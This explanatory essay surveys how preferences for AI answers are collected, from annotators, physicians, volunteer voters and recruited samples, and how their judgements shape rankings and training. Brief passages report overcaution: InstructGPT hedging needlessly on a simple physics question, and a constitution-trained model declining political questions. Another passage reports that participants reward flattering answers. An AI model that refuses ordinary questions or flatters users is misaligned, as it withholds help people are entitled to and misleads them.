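Nineteen annotators answered a voluntary survey about themselves. About three-quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and nearly 90% had a degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22%, or about four people, and Americans made up 17%. The percentages are very rough because so few people replied, and the half of the team that didn't reply may have been different.

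The annotators ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons, so a small team could produce a lot of data. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one person judge each comparison. When it checked, annotators agreed 72.6% of the time. Researchers in an earlier OpenAI project on summaries had agreed 73% of the time, so the disagreement wasn't necessarily due to carelessness.

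OpenAI's instructions also changed what counted as a good answer. While collecting training data, OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Suppose a user wants the note to the neighbour to mention a nonexistent fine for barking. An annotator might prefer the note that includes the fine under the first instruction, but should prefer the one that leaves it out under the second.

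Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI suspected that InstructGPT hedged too much partly because they had told annotators to reward humility about uncertain facts. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, for example, the model replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. The researchers didn't test their explanation by changing the instruction.

According to Ouyang and colleagues, the model learned the preferences of both the annotators and the researchers. They wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", because the researchers wrote the instructions and answered the annotators' questions in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers also had an influence, since most of the prompts came from them. For most of the project, OpenAI picked these customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees,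 which tilted the group toward the company's networks. Over 96% of the data was in English. The researchers did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences, and they thought it impossible to train one model that suits everyone.

OpenAI tested whether InstructGPT suited only the annotators who had trained it. A second group of annotators, who had not gone through the screening, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. Members of the second group also agreed with each other slightly more often, at 77.3%. In another test, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% of the choices made by other annotators.

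The screening therefore seems to have made little difference to these results. But the second group came from the same two suppliers, and InstructGPT was so much better at following instructions than GPT-3 that almost any group would probably have preferred it. Choosing between two good answers in different styles would have been a harder test.

### Specialists and written criteria

In September 2025 xAI laid off about 500 of the 1,500 people who annotated data for its chatbot, Grok, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off 500 Employees Tasked With Training Grok*. It told them it no longer needed most of its general tutors. It also announced that it would immediately expand its team of specialists tenfold, hiring in fields such as medicine and finance, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025). That growth may not have lasted, as *xAI Freezes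 Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure* (Miller, 2026), an article on an investor-news site, reported a pause in hiring specialists in June 2026.

NVIDIA also recruited specialists, requiring a relevant degree for questions about science and mathematics, experience as a software engineer for code, and fluency for questions in other languages. The companies Scale AI and Translated supplied more than 6,400 annotators in all, from 77 countries and regions.

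Specialists increasingly write the criteria for judging answers, as well as comparing answers. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes this work at Mercor, a company that says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. A writer the report calls Katya joined a project in which several hundred people invented questions that users might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and then listed in detail what made the answer ideal. Managers referred to the AI developer only as "the client". The project paused two days after she started, and Mercor then cancelled it.

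According to the report, AI companies pay for such criteria because advertisements and financial analyses, unlike code, have no automatic test that a model can learn from.

A checklist for the note about the barking dog might give 5 points for politeness and 3 for asking the neighbour to do something specific, and take away 5 for inventing a law. A polite note with a specific request would get all 8 points whatever its formatting, so headings and bold text affect the score less than they affect a vote. But the person who writes the checklist can decide in advance which of the two notes wins, by giving 3 points either to notes under 100 words or to notes that explain the noise rules.

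Pay varies widely. In 2025, *3DGen-Bench* paid $6 an hour. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test that includes university-level questions about images, paid experts $250. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), which collects advertisements from dozens of platforms, put the median advertised rate at $50 an hour on 5 December 2026. Only 18% of the jobs were open worldwide, so where people live still limits which answers they can be paid to judge.

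Advertised pay rates don't account for unpaid training or time spent waiting for work. US workers complain of both in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity. They also complain of time pressure and unclear standards for judging their work.

### HealthBench

In 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a public test of how well AI models answer health questions. It developed the test with 262 physicians from 26 specialties who had, between them, practised in 60 countries. The physicians helped define the criteria, wrote them and checked the automatic grading, according to National Law Review's *HealthBench*.

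The test contains 5,000 realistic conversations, each ending with a question for the model to answer. Physicians wrote a separate checklist for each conversation, with 48,562 criteria in total. According to TechRound, a criterion is worth up to 10 points, or a penalty if the answer would mislead the user. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model checks answers against the criteria, since having physicians grade every answer from every new model would be slow and expensive.

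OpenAI also made a smaller version of HealthBench with 3,671 conversations. According to AI News, it kept a criterion only if most of the physicians it consulted agreed it suited the conversation. These criteria should be the least controversial, but physicians still often disagreed about whether an answer met them.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 of the physicians. Usually two physicians judged whether an answer met a criterion, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. OpenAI reported agreement of 55% to 75% between physicians, presumably on a different measure.

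Physicians judged that a criterion was met 77% of the time. If they had made these judgments at random at the same rate, two of them would have agreed in about 65% of cases (0.77² + 0.23²). Pairs actually agreed in about 78% of cases, which makes kappa a little under 0.4. That is well below the 0.65 that the study of Bangladeshi comments required of its annotators, though the physicians had the harder task.

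Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in how strict the physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in the physicians' judgments. Leaving out the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points. Most of the variation was specific to individual cases, and nothing the researchers measured explained much of it.

The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation left out relevant facts or was ambiguous. True medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. OpenAI could therefore reduce disagreement somewhat by writing clearer cases, but missing or ambiguous information explained only about 3% of it.

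GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, so it is a reasonable substitute for one more physician. But when physicians disagree, its grade can't show which of them is right.

### The same answers before volunteers and experts

No published study seems to give the same answers to volunteers and to annotators working under a developer's guidelines. The closest comparisons use experts, whose pay the studies often don't mention. In one, by Chiang and colleagues, Berkeley graduate students usually agreed with Arena's voters.

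*VisionArena* (2024) reports a similar check on Arena's battles about images. Three doctoral students judged each of 100 battles again. Leaving out ties, they agreed with the original voters 72% of the time and with each other 77%. With ties included, the figures were 56% and 59%. For *SciArena* (2025), an open evaluation platform for questions about scientific literature, reviewers checked 133 community votes and found 98 clearly reasonable, 23 debatable and 12 wrong.

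Surge AI came to a much harsher conclusion. It disagreed with 52% of the 500 Arena votes it reviewed and called those votes wrong. The company sells paid annotation, so it benefits if people distrust volunteers, and it doesn't explain how it picked the votes or counted ties. The students in *VisionArena* disagreed with each other 41% of the time when ties counted, so 52% may be less damning than it sounds. Some of the votes Surge AI cites are plainly mistaken, though. One voter preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one.

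On this evidence, careful experts are somewhat more accurate than volunteers, but the gap is only a few points in the one study that measured it without a developer's most lopsided pairs of models. Cheap annotators can be worse than either. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether "they" refers to one person or several, had to discard the work of 23 of its 41 crowdworkers.

Open platforms can use checks too. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a public arena that counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers. In its first four days, 1,291 of 1,685 votes met this condition. Voters also passed 100 of 102 attention checks in which one answer was off-topic, so they evidently skip some of the reading more often than they miss an absurd answer.

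Experts may also value different things from the people who need the answer. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) looked at advice for people whose abusers use technology against them. Participants found the answers that experts had rated perfect no easier to act on than the others. Only 22 answers were rated perfect, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

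### Independence, languages, cost and openness

Volunteers are more independent of developers than hired annotators are, because no one tells them what to prefer and they don't lose income if they disagree. Researchers can protect hired annotators from some of this pressure. For *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a separate team managed 46 contractors and could exclude people only for reasons unrelated to the measures under test. The team excluded one person, and restoring that person's judgments changed the main result from 72.4% to 72.3%. But the researchers still wrote the guidelines, and the team could exclude people for low agreement with other annotators.

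Paid workers also have a reason to save time by using AI. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites an earlier estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers used language models for writing tasks. The share may differ when the task is choosing between answers, but if workers let a chatbot choose, the developer learns which answers the chatbot picks instead of which ones people prefer.

Arena's 2025 data covers over 100 languages, while NVIDIA's collection covers English and 13 others. Chinese makes up 30% of NVIDIA's non-English data, and Indonesian, the smallest, has about 170 pairs. But NVIDIA could require its annotators to be fluent, whereas Arena can't tell whether a voter reads a language well. HealthBench covers 49 languages, which shows that a developer can pay for much broader coverage than NVIDIA's.

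Volunteers are far cheaper than paid annotators. The experts who checked Arena's votes took three to five minutes per battle, which would cost about $2.50 to $4.20 at the median advertised rate of $50 an hour. Paying for one such judgment for each of the 9.2 million votes in Arena's text ranking would cost between $23 million and $39 million, before any fee for the company supplying the annotators. Discarded work also adds to the cost. In the pronoun study, it raised the price of crowdworkers from $41 to $93 per 100 usable examples, more than the $69 that the researchers paid local students.

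Neither recruited annotation nor volunteer voting is consistently more open. NVIDIA released its annotators' judgments along with the guidelines, and anyone can read HealthBench's criteria. Arena releases some votes but knows little about who cast them. Much of the annotation that AI companies buy for their own models is less open than these examples. Outsiders can't see the instructions or the judgments, and annotators like Katya don't know whose model they are training.

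### Annotators select themselves too

Hired annotators are still self-selected, because they choose to apply for the work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes them as professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people adding a second job and recent graduates who can't find a first one. People who are busy or content in their jobs are less likely to apply. The developer then chooses among the applicants. The PRISM and HUMAINE studies tried to match their participants to a population, but neither OpenAI, for InstructGPT, nor NVIDIA did this with its annotators.

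A developer can at least record who its annotators are and what instructions it gave them. If nearly all of them are under 35, it can hire older people. If a model hedges too much, the developer can look for the instruction that caused this. Arena could ask voters about themselves, but it couldn't decide who votes or make them follow guidelines.

Researchers often don't publish these records. For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to examine 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025. The papers often reported how researchers had recruited annotators and how much work the annotators did. They often left out the annotators' training, pay, language skills, demographic details and how closely they agreed, especially when the task was to evaluate models. Reporting improved over the period, but the study covers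 only published research. A company that pays for judgments of its own chatbot may have all of this information without being obliged to share it.

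## Samples recruited to match a population

Arena accepts whoever visits, and developers hire annotators who suit their purposes. Researchers who want to know what the public prefers can instead decide in advance whom to recruit. Three large studies of AI answers, HUMAINE, PRISM and Community Alignment, each did this in some form.

### Random samples and quotas

For a random sample, a researcher starts with a list that covers the whole population, such as a register of addresses, and picks entries by chance. People who are keen on AI are no more likely than others to be invited. People can still refuse, so some self-selection remains, but the researcher knows how many refused.

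Random samples are expensive, so many researchers use quotas. They look up the population's make-up in a census, set a number of places for each group and accept volunteers until the places are full. If 30% of adults are over 60, a study of 1,000 people includes 300 from that age group. Some researchers recruit extra people from small groups so that there are enough to analyse, then reweight the results to match the census (post-stratification).

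The volunteers usually come from an online panel, a pool of people who have signed up for paid studies. A quota controls how many 70-year-olds take part, but not which ones. A 70-year-old who has joined a panel and is willing to chat with an AI for a couple of pounds is probably more at ease with computers than most people of that age. They may not mind reading a full-page answer about a barking dog, with headings, while their friends would much prefer three sentences. As with Arena's voters, reweighting by group can't correct this difference.

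### How HUMAINE works

HUMAINE is a ranking of AI models by Prolific, a British company that sells access to its online panel. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* describes how Prolific paid 23,404 people in the United States and Britain £9 an hour to compare 28 models. All three authors work for Prolific, and the company's *HUMAINE* page presents the ranking as a service for AI labs. Prolific would benefit if labs concluded that they needed recruited participants instead of volunteers. It has published the participants' judgments but not the conversations, so others can check its calculations.

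Prolific recruited from 22 groups. In each country, it set quotas for three age bands, four ethnic groups and supporters of different parties (three groups in the US and five in Britain). Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. The groups overlap, so a 25-year-old Hispanic Democrat could take part as a member of three.

Participants chose their own topic, and each message they typed went to two unnamed models at once. Conversations had to last at least three turns, and the median was six. An AI monitor warned people who typed single words or pasted the same message repeatedly, and Prolific removed anyone who got three warnings, which was less than 1.6% of the sample. Sending the same messages to both models keeps the comparison fair but makes the conversation a little unnatural. If a participant requests a note about a barking dog, one model may ask how long the dog has been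 barking while the other writes the note, and the participant's next message has to suit both.

Participants then answered five questions about which model was better, with a tie allowed each time:

- Which did the task and reasoned better?
- Which communicated better?
- Which adapted better as the conversation went on?
- Which was more trustworthy, ethical and safe?
- Which was better overall?

The first four questions came from a pilot study in which 514 Americans rated models on 30 qualities. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so Prolific merged them. Even after the merging, a single underlying factor accounts for 65% of the variation in people's answers to the five questions, according to Prolific's June 2026 update, *The State of HUMAINE*. Much of what a participant reports is therefore one general impression of which model they liked.

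The statistical model extends Arena's formula. Each AI model has one overall strength, as on Arena, plus a small adjustment for each group. To predict how a 25-year-old Hispanic Democrat would choose between models A and B, the formula adds A's adjustments for that person's age, ethnicity and politics to A's overall strength. It does the same for B, and the difference between the two totals gives the chances of a win, a tie and a loss.

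A computer estimates all these numbers together. It keeps each adjustment close to zero unless many comparisons support a larger one, so a few odd votes can't make a small group look very different. For the main ranking, it weights each group's adjustments by the group's share of the census population.

Adding up separate adjustments assumes that age, for example, makes the same difference whatever a person's politics. Prolific tested this by looking at how often people chose a tie. In the US, only 7% of the variation between combinations of age and politics came from the two interacting rather than from their separate effects, so the assumption worked well. In Britain the figure was 35%, and 50% for politics and ethnicity. Some British groups were very small, with only 26 observations from Black supporters of Reform UK, so the higher British figures are probably partly due to chance.

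### What HUMAINE found

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first of the 28 models on participants' overall preference, with a 95.6% probability of being the best. The order of the others depended more on who was judging. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it ranked second among the younger group and tenth among the older one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better among older people than younger ones, and ranked first among the older group in both countries.

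Some of this movement is chance. A typical group's comparisons, spread over 28 models, come to only about 150 per model, and many models in the lower half of the ranking were too close to separate. But the groups were of similar size, so chance should have moved the ranks about as much for politics and ethnicity as for age, and the larger figure for age probably reflects a real difference. It is less clear whether politics matters more than ethnicity. Prolific's *HUMAINE* (2025), which announced the first results with 27 models, described disagreement as moderate between ethnic groups and low between political groups, the opposite order. It also said the differences between groups weren't large enough to fundamentally change the top of the ranking.

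Participants chose a tie on 65% of the questions about trust and safety, compared with 10% of those about the overall winner. The models may have been about equally safe, or the conversations may not have tested their safety. Someone planning a week of dinners is unlikely to find out how either model would respond to a person in crisis. An AI company would learn little about whether its model is safe by asking the public to chat with it, however carefully it chose the sample.

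Older people found it harder to choose. Ties on the overall question rose from 9.7% among people under 35 to 12.5% among those 55 and over, and ties on task performance rose from 32% to 39%.

### Compared with Arena

When BGR's *These 7 AI Chatbots Are Better Than ChatGPT, According To Users* reported the HUMAINE results, Gemini 2.5 Pro led both HUMAINE and Arena, but the runners-up differed. Arena's were Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus and an OpenAI model, while HUMAINE's came from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. The two rankings may not have included the same versions of each company's models.

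The table compares six models that appeared in both the HUMAINE and Arena rankings. HUMAINE's places are from its ranking of 28 models. Storyboard18's *Here are top 10 AI models that surpass ChatGPT* (2025) reported the eighth place for GPT-4.1. Arena's places are from 22 November 2026, when newer models had pushed all six down the list, so only the order of the six relative to each other is comparable.

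| Model | HUMAINE, out of 28 | Arena, out of 427 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1st | 95th |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 2nd | 177th |
| Magistral Medium | In the group just behind | 293rd |
| Grok 4 | In the group just behind | 160th |
| Grok 3 | In the group just behind | 158th |
| GPT-4.1 | 8th | 152nd |

Magistral Medium shows the biggest difference. It was among HUMAINE's leaders, but on Arena it is more than 100 places below the other five. The age of Arena's voters, who many people assume are younger than the public, can't explain this gap. Magistral Medium was most popular with HUMAINE's youngest participants, so if age were the main difference between the two crowds, Arena should have ranked it higher than HUMAINE did.

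The two rankings also differ on models that reason at length before answering. On Arena, OpenAI's GPT-5 is 113th and o3 is 119th, both well ahead of GPT-4.1. In HUMAINE's July 2026 ranking of 54 models, both were behind GPT-4.1, with o3 40th, GPT-5 42nd and GPT-4.1 about level with the model in 27th place (Bhatia, 2026, *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard*).

Bhatia, writing for Prolific, attributes this to what participants ask. Fewer than 3% of their conversations were requests for technical help, and about four in ten judgments of task performance were ties. If both models can plan a trip competently, people choose the one they enjoyed talking to more. On Arena, by contrast, about a quarter of prompts in the data LMArena (2025) released involved code, and fewer than a fifth of conversations went beyond one turn.

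HUMAINE's participants were paid, asked the models different questions and talked to them for longer than Arena's voters did, so it is impossible to tell how much the sample itself changed the ranking. Arena publishes dated past rankings, so a researcher could compare the same models in the same month, but the prompts and conversations would still differ. Isolating the sample's effect would require voters and recruited participants to judge identical answers.

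HUMAINE offers some evidence on flattery and confidence, which Arena's analyses of style don't measure directly. Prolific used an AI model to score the conversations and compared answers, adjusting for each model's strength. An answer that was one standard deviation more flattering had 12% higher odds of winning, which would raise a 50% chance to about 53%. Answers that expressed appropriate doubt did slightly worse than overconfident ones. Longer answers had no advantage, unlike on Arena and compar:IA.

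Longer answers had no advantage, which could be because of the participants, the everyday topics or the longer conversations, in which a wordy model becomes tiring. The flattery result matters more for anyone who hopes a better sample will produce better training data, because people recruited to match the public also like flattery. A developer who trained on their choices would still have to correct for it.

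### PRISM

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covered more of the world than HUMAINE and directly tested what happens when some people choose a model for others. However, the study dates from late 2023 and its models are long obsolete. The researchers used Prolific to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They matched the US and British samples to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. For other countries, they ran 33 smaller studies, balanced by gender where possible.

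The matching was imperfect. Even the American and British samples differed somewhat from recent census data, and the researchers could only partly correct for this. The whole group was disproportionately white, Western and educated, and everyone spoke English. About 84% had used language models directly or through other products, probably well above the share among the public in 2023.

Participants first filled in a survey about themselves and what they wanted from AI. They then had up to six conversations with models, two on any subject, two on something that reflected their values and two on something controversial. Four of the 21 models answered the first message of each conversation, and participants rated each answer on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect". The researchers told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, so length could have little effect on the ratings.

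Model rankings changed with the participants' region. PaLM 2, a Google model, ranked four places lower among Americans than overall. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. Kirk and colleagues found that random groups of 100 people produced noticeably different rankings, so some of these regional shifts may be due to chance.

The same method placed OpenAI's GPT models clearly higher on Arena's data than on PRISM's. The cause is as hard to identify as it is for HUMAINE, because PRISM's participants had talked about abortion and religion, while many of Arena's voters had asked for code.

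Kirk and colleagues then ran a simulation on the US and British samples. They drew a small group, found its favourite model and checked how everyone else had rated that model. Larger groups chose models that suited the whole population better. In the US, groups of 100 men tended to choose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by groups of 100 people drawn from the whole sample.

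A group of 100 white Americans tended to choose a model with a slightly higher average rating across the whole population than a mixed group of 100 did, but that model suited people who weren't white less well. A developer who checks only the average wouldn't notice this.

No group could have found a model that pleased everyone. When Americans saw the most popular model beside three others, they chose it at most 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

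### Community Alignment and the choice of answers

Even a perfectly representative sample of people can't reveal a preference for answers that no one offers them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Meta, argue in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that many preferences stay hidden because AI models give such similar answers.

The researchers began by surveying 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited the participants to match each country's population by age, gender, education and region, and in the US also by race. They saw everyday requests in their own language, with four answers to each. One was the ordinary answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. The researchers prepared the other three so that two reflected opposite values and one was balanced.

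The main analysis used two contrasts from international research on values. The first is between traditional or religious values and secular ones. For example, someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss might want comfort that draws on their faith, or a secular reply. The second is between "survival" values, such as economic and physical security, and self-expression.

In all five countries, people's average scores clustered around the balanced answers but varied widely. The answers of 21 AI models hardly varied. In English, nearly all of them leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and their range covered only 41% of people's scores.

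The survey may exaggerate how much people disagree in ordinary use, since the researchers wrote the answers to contrast with one another. They also left out the times when participants chose the ordinary Llama answer. But the finding about the models doesn't depend on either decision. When a model answered the same request four times, at least one answer was traditional only 15% of the time, on average, and at least one had survival values 30% of the time.

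To remedy this, Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write four answers together and told it that the answers should "represent diverse values". Traditional answers then appeared in 60% of sets and survival answers in 53%.

To test whether this made preferences easier to learn, they took prompts from PRISM and prepared three sets of answers:

- separate answers from one Llama model
- PRISM's original answers, from 21 different models
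- answers that one Llama model wrote together, with instructions to vary the values

An AI judge then chose the answers closest to a particular value, simulating a person who always prefers, for example, traditional answers. The researchers fine-tuned models on these choices and compared them with the original models. Models trained on the first two sets did little better than chance at expressing the value, while those trained on the third won about 70% to 90% of comparisons.

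A real person would be less consistent than the judge, so training on human choices would probably work less well. Still, the poor result with PRISM's original answers points to a risk for Arena too. Arena's answers come from many companies' models, but that doesn't guarantee voters a real choice if the models share the same outlook. Recruiting more religious voters would barely change the training data if neither answer in a battle ever drew on faith.

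Meta's Community Alignment dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For the first message in each conversation, annotators chose among three deliberately varied answers and one ordinary Llama answer. The typical annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much people disagree about the same answers, which is impossible when everyone writes their own prompts.

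Meta hired these annotators through a data-labelling platform, at $28 to $90 an hour, so they aren't the people YouGov surveyed. Subsets totalling 2,215 people are balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Zhang and colleagues avoid calling these subsets representative because, unlike the survey respondents, the annotators weren't matched by education or region. PRISM used the word for samples matched on the same three characteristics, so "representative" can mean different things in different studies.

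### Groups and individuals

Age made a clear difference in HUMAINE, but it does little to predict which answer someone will choose. Prolific's June 2026 update reports that demographics explain "about 1% of how people judge". The 1% refers to how much participants wrote in their optional comments, which Prolific uses as a measure of engagement, and not to which answers they preferred. Prolific also sorted people's judgments by style, such as whether one model won on every question or won overall despite losing on trust, and found almost no relationship between style and demographics.

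Even if demographics explained just 1% of the choices themselves, they could still change a ranking. Suppose a population has two equally large groups, and 55% of one group and 45% of the other prefer model A to model B. Belonging to one group or the other explains exactly 1% of the variation in their choices:

0.05² / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.01

Guessing each person's choice from their group would be right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. But on Arena's rating scale, A would lead by 35 points in the first group and trail by 35 in the second. That 70-point difference is larger than the gap between the first and thirtieth models in Arena's overall ranking in late 2025.

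HUMAINE's results fit this pattern. DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship ranked three to four places higher in the US than in Britain, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models ranked three to four places higher in Britain. These small differences between people become visible only when thousands of judgments are combined.

The differences between individuals are larger but harder to explain. Prolific tried to predict participants' choices from their conversations and was right about 66% of the time. Adding a person's past judgments improved this by only about one percentage point. People tended to repeat their style of judging, about 2.7 times as often as expected by chance. Their history helped predict whether they would choose a tie, but hardly helped predict which model they would choose.

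The remaining third of choices could reflect stable personal taste that Prolific's methods missed, or people choosing differently from one day to the next. To find out, Prolific would have to ask the same people to judge the same answers twice, which it plans to do but hadn't done by June 2026. PRISM points to at least some real disagreement, since people who asked nearly identical questions, such as whether God exists, preferred different answers.

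Matching a sample by age and ethnicity therefore corrects for some differences that matter to a ranking, but it may miss more important ones. On Showdown, people in different professions preferred different answers even after researchers controlled for topic, and none of these three studies set quotas for profession. Prolific is now asking HUMAINE's participants about their psychology, decision-making and attitudes to AI, to see whether these explain more than demographics do. If they do, researchers would still need data on how common each trait is in the whole population to set quotas, and a census doesn't provide that.

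## Public deliberation about how AI should answer

Arena's voters, NVIDIA's annotators and PRISM's participants all judged particular answers, but developers can also ask people about general rules. People might decide whether an AI should keep its answers short, or whether it should bring up the law when no one has asked, rather than choose between two notes about a barking dog. These exercises produce a text that anyone can read and dispute. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that written principles are easier for the public to understand and debate than "opaque choices by crowdworkers".

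### Consultation and deliberation

In a consultation, people submit or rate views on their own. Deliberation adds discussion, usually after participants have heard from experts and from people who disagree, and they may change their minds. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* explains that deliberation is based on the idea that people affected by a policy should be able to discuss it and understand the reasons for it. Consultation is easier to run with large numbers of people, but it may record opinions formed in a few seconds.

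### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic trains its models partly on a constitution, a set of written principles. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that develops ways for the public to influence technology, to train an experimental model on principles from about 1,000 Americans. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes each step.

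A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and geography, but couldn't match by race. The researchers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the public, though the researchers assumed it wouldn't bias the sample much.

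Participants used Polis, an online tool, to agree with, disagree with or pass on statements about how an AI should behave. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements for others to vote on. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. They didn't discuss the statements with one another, so this was a consultation, although Huang and colleagues call Polis a platform for online deliberation.

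The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. They treated "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no way to report anything. That was true of a chatbot in 2023, but the statement still expressed an opinion about what AI should do, and an agent that can send email could now act on it.

Even if all the votes had gone to the 275 remaining statements, each would have received only about 139 on average, so only a minority of participants voted on any given statement.

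To choose among the statements, software sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted. The larger had about two-thirds of the people. Each statement then got a score:

group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Suppose 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one support a statement. About 76% of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.38. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74.

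The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, then took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. They wanted the two texts to be similar in length so that the training would work. The resulting cut-off score was 0.723, which two equally supportive groups would reach only if about 85% of each agreed.

This cut-off is much stricter than a majority, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The formula protects the smaller of the two groups but not a minority too small to form a group, and it drops the questions on which people are most divided. The public's constitution therefore mostly lists things that few people would oppose.

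Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and turned them into instructions for choosing between answers. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

In Constitutional AI, an AI judge replaces the voter. The model writes two answers to a prompt, the judge picks the one that better fits a principle, and developers train a reward model on many such choices. Under one of the public's principles, the judge should prefer "clear and concise answers". A judge applying it to the barking dog example would probably pick the three friendly sentences, while a judge applying a principle about thoughtfulness might pick the full page.

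An idea that appears in several principles has more influence on training. The word "harmless" appears six times in Anthropic's constitution, but the researchers removed repetition from the public's version. Some of the difference between the resulting models could therefore come from this editing rather than from what the public wanted.

### How the public's model compared

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the ideas in the two texts overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. It also described good behaviour more often than it prohibited bad behaviour.

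The models scored within half a percentage point of each other on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information to answer it. Hired raters found no clear difference in helpfulness.

The raters also compared the models on harm. The scores differed by only 22 points, which corresponds to the higher-scoring model winning about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call the measure "harmlessness" in their text but "harmfulness" in their table of results, so it isn't clear which model did better.

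When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained at length why it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. On questions of political opinion, though, the public's model seems to have declined more often. Although a sample of the public had written its rules, its answers matched those of Americans slightly less well than the standard model's did, by 2 to 3 percentage points across the political spectrum. This makes sense if people want an AI to be impartial rather than share their opinions, a preference that a survey of their opinions would not measure.

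The experiment did not directly test whether the model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that no one had yet investigated how far such models follow each principle in their constitutions. Both models learned to be helpful from the same human feedback, so the public's text guided only part of the training. Paid raters from Surge AI compared the finished models. Huang and colleagues don't report asking the 1,002 participants whether they liked the model their rules had produced.

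### OpenAI's collective alignment study

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries about AI answers, then used the results to revise its rules. About a third of them lived in the United States, and the others lived in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, India and Japan. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

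Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where values matter, ranked four answers to each prompt and explained the ranking. Three of the answers reflected different views of what a good answer is, and the fourth was an ordinary one from GPT-4o. Participants did not read the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave.

OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

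The 80% figure depends on how the ranker interprets the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that a sentence such as "The model should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum" can lead to different rankings. The ranker had also been trained on human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Model Spec.

OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, an AI model looked for patterns, proposed new wording and tested whether that wording made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. The researcher noticed in one conversation that people would want the model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed. OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided which changes to adopt.

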